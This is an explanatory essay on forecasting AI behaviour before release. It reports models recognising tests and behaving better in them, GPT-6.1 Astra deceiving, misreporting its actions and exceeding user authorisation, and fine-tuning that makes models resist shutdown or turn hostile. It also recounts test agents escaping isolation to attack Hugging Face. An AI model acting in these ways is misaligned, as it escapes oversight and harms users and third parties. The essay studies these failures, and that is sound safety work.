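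To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay or from chance. Differences caused by the replay explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that their software produced replies slightly differently from the software that serves customers. They say they have since fixed this, but only another blind forecast can show whether the fix was enough.

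Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other things that change. Giving an untested model access to the real ones could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a second model to simulate the tools. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

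They then showed a judge, also a language model, the real and simulated versions of each session and asked which was real. Without the extra materials, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With them, it did so 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. This partly solves the problem of the shop's agent, whose copy cannot issue a real refund, though a simulated customer might still be more patient than a real one.

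### Failures too rare to turn up in a sample

A replay can measure only what happens in it. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, and its developer replays a million. The chance that the failure appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or roughly 10 per cent. A service with 100 million conversations a day would see the failure about ten times daily, yet nine times out of ten the developer would have found nothing. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of its experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages.

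Testers can learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely each request is to get a bad reply. A model that samples its words has some probability of answering a given request badly, even if the one reply the tester saw was fine. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, call this the request's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They found that the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

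Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad reply, or 10^−6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the forecast continues like this:

| Number of requests | Chance of a bad reply to the most dangerous one |
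|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The developer has measured only the values in the first two rows. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They justify the line's shape with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

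Tests of the method on Claude models used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, not just the worst ones, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

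Small risks also add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 86 per cent.

Measuring such small probabilities by repeating the same question takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose its top-scoring token. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of them.

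To avoid producing so many replies, testers use *importance sampling*. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its bad replies, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain bad reply once in 10 tries and the original would give it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a case. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The correction requires the original model's probability for each reply, so testers need more access to the model than an ordinary user has.

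Both methods still need realistic test requests. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. If criminals change their wording after the first hundred refusals, that assumption fails and the forecast may be wrong.

### Predicting success on a single question

Users can't tell from a failure rate which cases will go wrong. If a model gets 80 per cent of the questions in a mathematics exam right, a user with one particular question still knows only that average, like a passenger in a self-driving car whose failures follow no known pattern. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to improve on the average by comparing the abilities a question requires with those the model has.

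They wrote 18 scales for skills such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 (the question doesn't require the skill) to 5 and above. A language model rates every question on every scale. The ability of a model being tested on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

In a simplified example with four scales, a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2, so the method gives a reason for its prediction. For real forecasts, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical program on the ratings and past results of each model. They used 16,108 questions and 15 models, the most capable of which was OpenAI's o1.

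They measured accuracy by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong, and checking how often the program had rated the first more likely to be answered correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same kinds of task as in training | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 |
| Whole new collections of tests | 0.75 |

The program's percentages were also close to the real success rates on average, differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new collections. A shop could use such forecasts to send difficult disputes to a person and leave the rest to the agent.

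In these results, models didn't become steadily harder to predict as they became more capable. On familiar tasks, the score was 0.77 for Davinci-002, an old model that got 16 per cent of the questions right, 0.88 for GPT-4o (71 per cent right) and 0.85 for o1 (84 per cent right). But on new collections, the score fell most for the models trained to reason at length, including o1, by between 0.05 and 0.11. Zhou and colleagues think the main reason is that their questions didn't cover enough combinations of demands and included too few that the best models find hard. That may be right, but testers would need much harder questions to check it now, because 2026 models are stronger still.

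The method predicts whether a model will get an answer right, but not whether it will lie about how it got the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other researchers could add scales for this.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and it can break that assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it takes the situation to be real and in 0.1 per cent when it takes it for a test. If it recognises 98 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rate of

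0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

If the model mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, its true rate of misbehaviour in use is about 4.8 per cent, 24 times the rate measured in tests. More tests of the same kind would only make the testers surer of the wrong figure. Tests could also overstate the rate if the model takes a scenario for fiction and does things it would not do to a real company.

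Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of traditional test, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

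A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone might check or judge its work. They found it in 62 to 76 per cent of the records from tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, but in 0.12 per cent of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

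This is good evidence that replaying real requests removes the most obvious clues that a model is being tested. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* mentions that, in both settings, a model may still suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. A more capable model might also notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, or keep its suspicions out of its written reasoning. The comparison with real conversations after release is a stronger check because it measures misbehaviour directly and doesn't depend on reading the model's suspicions correctly.

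### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and did not always accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what its user had authorised, without checking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, did not name.

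OpenAI discovered these traits by testing a model it had already trained, which is easier than predicting them before training. The company had planned an October launch, so it presumably expected the model to pass. To predict the failure before training, it would have had to work out from its choice of data and rewards that the new model would exceed its instructions more often than the old one. Scaling laws are little help with this because they predict a model's average error or its score on a task, and a model can get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at asking permission.

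Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a choice between persistence and staying within limits. Someone who knew that OpenAI wanted a more persistent model could reasonably have guessed that the model would sometimes carry on when it should have stopped. But OpenAI could not have used that guess to work out how often this would happen, or whether the model would be safe enough to release.

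Testing answered the second question in time to protect the public, but only after OpenAI had paid for the training. The press reports give no rates, so nobody outside the company can say how often users would have encountered the problem. If the model recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them, the rate in ordinary use could have been higher than OpenAI measured.

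## Predicting what a model will do in circumstances unlike those it was tested in

Replaying old conversations works as a forecast because users mostly ask for the same things from one month to the next, but conditions still change. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's rates of misbehaviour often varied more between different weeks than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. A developer may also need to predict behaviour in conditions that no record covers, such as a hospital with different patients or a thousand copies of an agent working side by side.

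### What past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how much an observer can infer about an idealised agent. They assume that the agent has a *world model*, an internal account of what causes what, and always picks the action that is best according to that model. They also assume that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in its training environment. The observer can see everything that happens in that environment, but cannot see the world model.

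The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action because, under every world model that fits the record, some other action scores higher. It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all actions but one. Suppose a shop's agent can refund a customer, replace the goods or refuse. It is weakly predictable if the observer can be sure it won't refuse, and strongly predictable if she can be sure it will replace the goods. Weak predictability is often enough for safety, as long as the action she can rule out is the dangerous one.

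Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and the observer cannot tell which kind a patient is.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Level 0 | Fails | Works |
| 3 | Level 0 | Works | Fails |
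| 4 | Level 1 | Works | Works |
| 5 | Level 0 | Fails | Fails |

A works for two kinds in five and B for three, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for kinds 1 and 4. But nobody has ever treated kinds 2, 3 and 5 at level 1, so the record contains no evidence of what would happen to them. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both fit the record perfectly:

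| Patients | Share A helps | Share B helps | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

In the first model, B would help kinds 3 and 5 at the new blood pressure, and A would help none of the three untested kinds. In the second model, A would help all three and B would help none. The observer could watch a million of the original patients without learning which model the AI uses, so she cannot predict its choice.

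The general theorem rests on the same reasoning. From the record, the observer knows what happens to 40 per cent of the patients but not to the other 60 per cent. A must help at least 20 per cent of all patients and could help up to 80 per cent, while B must help at least 40 per cent and could help everyone. The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case, so neither can be ruled out here. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact, meaning that if it does not rule out an action, some world model that fits the record would make the agent choose that action.

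A simple version of the theorem shows how demanding it is. Let p be the share of training cases that already met the new condition, and let a and b be the success rates of two actions in those cases. The observer can rule out the first action only if

b − a > (1 − p)/p

If p is 0.9, a lead of just over 0.11 is enough. If p is a half or less, no lead is enough, because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. Behaviour alone therefore supports a firm prediction only about familiar conditions, those the agent met more than half the time in training.

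The observer does even worse if the agent learns that something has changed but nobody can say how it changed. She then can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains. She also can't rule out any action if the agent has picked up a substitute for its intended goal and she knows nothing about how the two are related.

These limits are so strict because they allow every world model that fits the AI's past choices, however contrived. A doctor who knew how the drugs worked would find some models much more plausible than others, and would often guess correctly. But the guess relies on the doctor's knowledge of medicine and assumes that the AI has learned the same medicine, which its past choices can't confirm.

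The two models differ only in how kinds 2, 3 and 5 would respond at level 1, so an observer who could read the AI's belief about this from its weights would know which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues show that partial knowledge also helps, because the bounds become strictly narrower if the observer knows that, after allowing for some third, measured factor, no hidden factor links blood pressure to the outcome. Interpretability methods cannot yet reliably supply such facts for large networks. Testing the AI on a few patients who take the second drug would be easier, but the testers would first have to think of that drug.

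### Narrow training with broad effects

In the medical example, the AI stays the same while the patients change. Developers can also change the AI itself by training it further on a narrow task (*fine-tuning*), which can alter its behaviour in areas they didn't mean to affect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

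Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by having another model grade each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well it fits what developers want from an assistant. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data and then asked questions unrelated to that data. Harmless training data can also produce misaligned replies. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of aesthetic and scatological preferences, and 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent replies were misaligned.

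Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets to find out whether the answers in the training data cause the effect. For twelve datasets, they also fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. These copies hardly changed, so neither the topic nor the extra training explains the effect. They also left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is only doing what it was taught when it gives more of it.

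They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination, and scored each change as

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100. Averaged over all the datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to the models' size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect plain damage, since it also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability. Qwen may have escaped because the training method left much of its unusual design untouched. A developer who had seen only one of these models would have made a very bad forecast for the other.

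Even the original finding did not fully carry over. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had made standard, but their tendency to discriminate had shifted by 0.18, a change that the misalignment rate did not reveal. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

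### Forecasts from the training data

A warning before training would help developers most. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experts can give one. The team built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They found 6,575 that each caused at least one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They then asked machine learning researchers to read examples from 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause.

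Of the answers given by the 21 researchers who passed an attention check, 63 per cent named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. About 67 per cent of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so a person who gave that answer every time would apparently have scored higher than the researchers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent, partly by giving that answer often. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57 per cent, the researchers 21 per cent and random guessing 12.5 per cent.

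These figures probably understate how well experts can predict the effects of ordinary data, since the search deliberately favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess. Some of the effects also did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But companies do get such surprises. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which became more dishonest because of a dataset about business skills. This side effect was discovered after the model was in use.

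Other researchers look for warnings inside the network. One tool is the *persona vector*, a direction in a network's internal readings that corresponds to a character trait, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025 and which developers can use to screen training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a related method that needs no list of traits. It has three steps:

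1. Run the untrained model on the candidate data and average its internal readings.
2. Multiply this average by a number α and add it to the model's readings while it answers test questions.
3. Take the answers as a forecast of what the model would say after training on the data.

They tested this on data biased towards a particular animal, place or politician that the data never mentioned. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

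| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were good. The third predicted the right direction of change but the wrong size, and the fourth predicted the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, whereas a developer making a real forecast would have to choose α without knowing the answer. Still, the method took about a fifth to a quarter as long as training this model, and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious by reading the data.

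For insecure code, the method forecast that the model's rate of unsafe answers to a set of attacks would rise from 40.8 to 44.9 per cent, and the actual rate was 45.4. The forecast's accuracy is less impressive given that secure code raised the rate even more, to 47.9 per cent. In this model, at least, the flaws in the code don't seem to have caused the increase.

Prediction gets much easier once the model has been through training and someone has measured its behaviour in one area. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how far the habit spread to others. They found that the two rates nearly follow a straight line after a standard transformation:

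Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8, the forecast for a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would be unsafe advice on home repairs 31 per cent of the time. If the model gave unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time, the forecast for home repairs would be 62 per cent.

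Mukherjee and colleagues then predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Unsafe habits spread from sports to medicine far less in OLMo-3-7B than in the other models. The method requires a line for each pair of subjects, so it can't be used to predict behavior in a subject that nobody has measured.

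In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal readings on a test question, taken before fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Like the other results, this suggests that the side effects of training follow regular patterns, even though people who read the data rarely foresee those effects.

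### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity test and had meant to keep them isolated during it.

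METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

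The most important failure was that the isolation, which was supposed to be a guarantee, did not hold. If it had, OpenAI could have kept Hugging Face safe without predicting anything else about the agents. Outcome prediction also failed, since OpenAI presumably expected the test to end in scores, not a break-in at another company. Capability prediction held up better. A cybersecurity test measures how well agents can attack computer systems, so their ability to do so can't have been a complete surprise.

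Rate prediction also failed. About 58 per cent of the agents took part, too many for this to be a rare event that a small sample had missed. But the agents were in contact with one another, so the 700 decisions to take part were not independent. A developer could test a single agent a million times, see no attack and still learn little about what 1,200 agents would do once they could talk to one another. As with the medical AI, the tests would cover different conditions from those in the forecast.

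Bostrom's method is to ask what would be useful for a wide range of goals. Knowing how the scoring works is useful to almost any agent whose training rewarded high scores, so someone using this method could have predicted the agents' aim. But the same reasoning would have predicted, at least as confidently, that the agents would go after the answers, which METR did not find to be their main motive. OpenAI could have used the method to conclude, correctly, that it should protect everything connected with the scoring, but not to predict that Hugging Face would be the target.

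### Bad engineering or a result of training

Some researchers see surprises of this kind as ordinary engineering failures. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed emergent misalignment consistently. The models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so in most cases developers could avoid the problem by stopping training earlier and still keep more than 90 per cent of the gain on the task. Where developers couldn't stop early, training in smaller steps removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe habits generally spread less to other subjects when they adjusted only the last few layers of a network. The break-in at Hugging Face also fits this view, because better isolation would have prevented it.

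Others think the surprises come from training itself, because developers choose what a model is trained on but not how far it generalizes from that training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different early training, one of which showed much less misalignment than usual before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that existing remedies reduce the problem without removing it, and that some only hide it, so a model passes the usual tests but misbehaves when something in its context triggers the misbehavior.

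The two camps partly disagree about facts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* links the problem to large models, mostly above 200 billion weights, but Domingues and colleagues found the biggest shift in a model with 14 billion. The two studies used different training settings and tests, and the count of 2 models in 12 includes only models that showed a consistent effect.

But the two views are compatible. A failure can follow from how networks learn and still be preventable by a developer who knows about it, just as paint prevents rust even though rust follows from the chemistry of iron. Early stopping, however, works only if someone is measuring the right behaviour while the model trains, and nobody measured whether training on insecure code made models hostile to humanity until Betley and colleagues had seen it happen. The engineering view is therefore more convincing for failures that developers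 have already seen than for new ones.

### Wrong goals and random mistakes

How much we can predict about a failure also depends on whether it serves a goal. A driver who secretly wants you to miss your flight is predictable once you know his plan, because each turn will serve it, whereas a drunk driver might end up anywhere. Vingean uncertainty, in which we are unsure of a machine's next move but confident of the result, requires a machine whose actions serve a goal.

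Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common in language models. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. For example, suppose three agents should each refund $100:

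| Agent's payments | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $130 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| $60 or $140, equally often | 0 | 1,600 | 1 |
| $110 or $150, equally often | 900 | 400 | 0.31 |

A manager can predict exactly what the first agent will do. For the second, she can predict only how often each mistake will occur.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The pattern also held among different attempts at the same question, so it does not seem to arise only because harder questions need more reasoning. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were much less consistent, although they were about as accurate on average.

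The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

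A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several attempts, which cuts it in proportion to the number of attempts. That works for exam questions but not for an agent's irreversible actions, such as sending money.

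Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, developers should expect to forecast how often such failures happen but not how any one of them will turn out. But the evidence comes from 2025 models, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A more important weakness is that the tasks had clear right answers, so the researchers' measure of success matched what they actually wanted. When training rewards the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues would expect bias to dominate as models improve.

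The attack on Hugging Face looks more like that second case. Hundreds of agents making unrelated mistakes would not all attack the same company, and if METR is right about their motive, they shared an interest in how the test was scored. Their error was coherent enough that someone who knew about that interest could have predicted roughly what they would try to find out, but OpenAI learned of the interest only afterwards.
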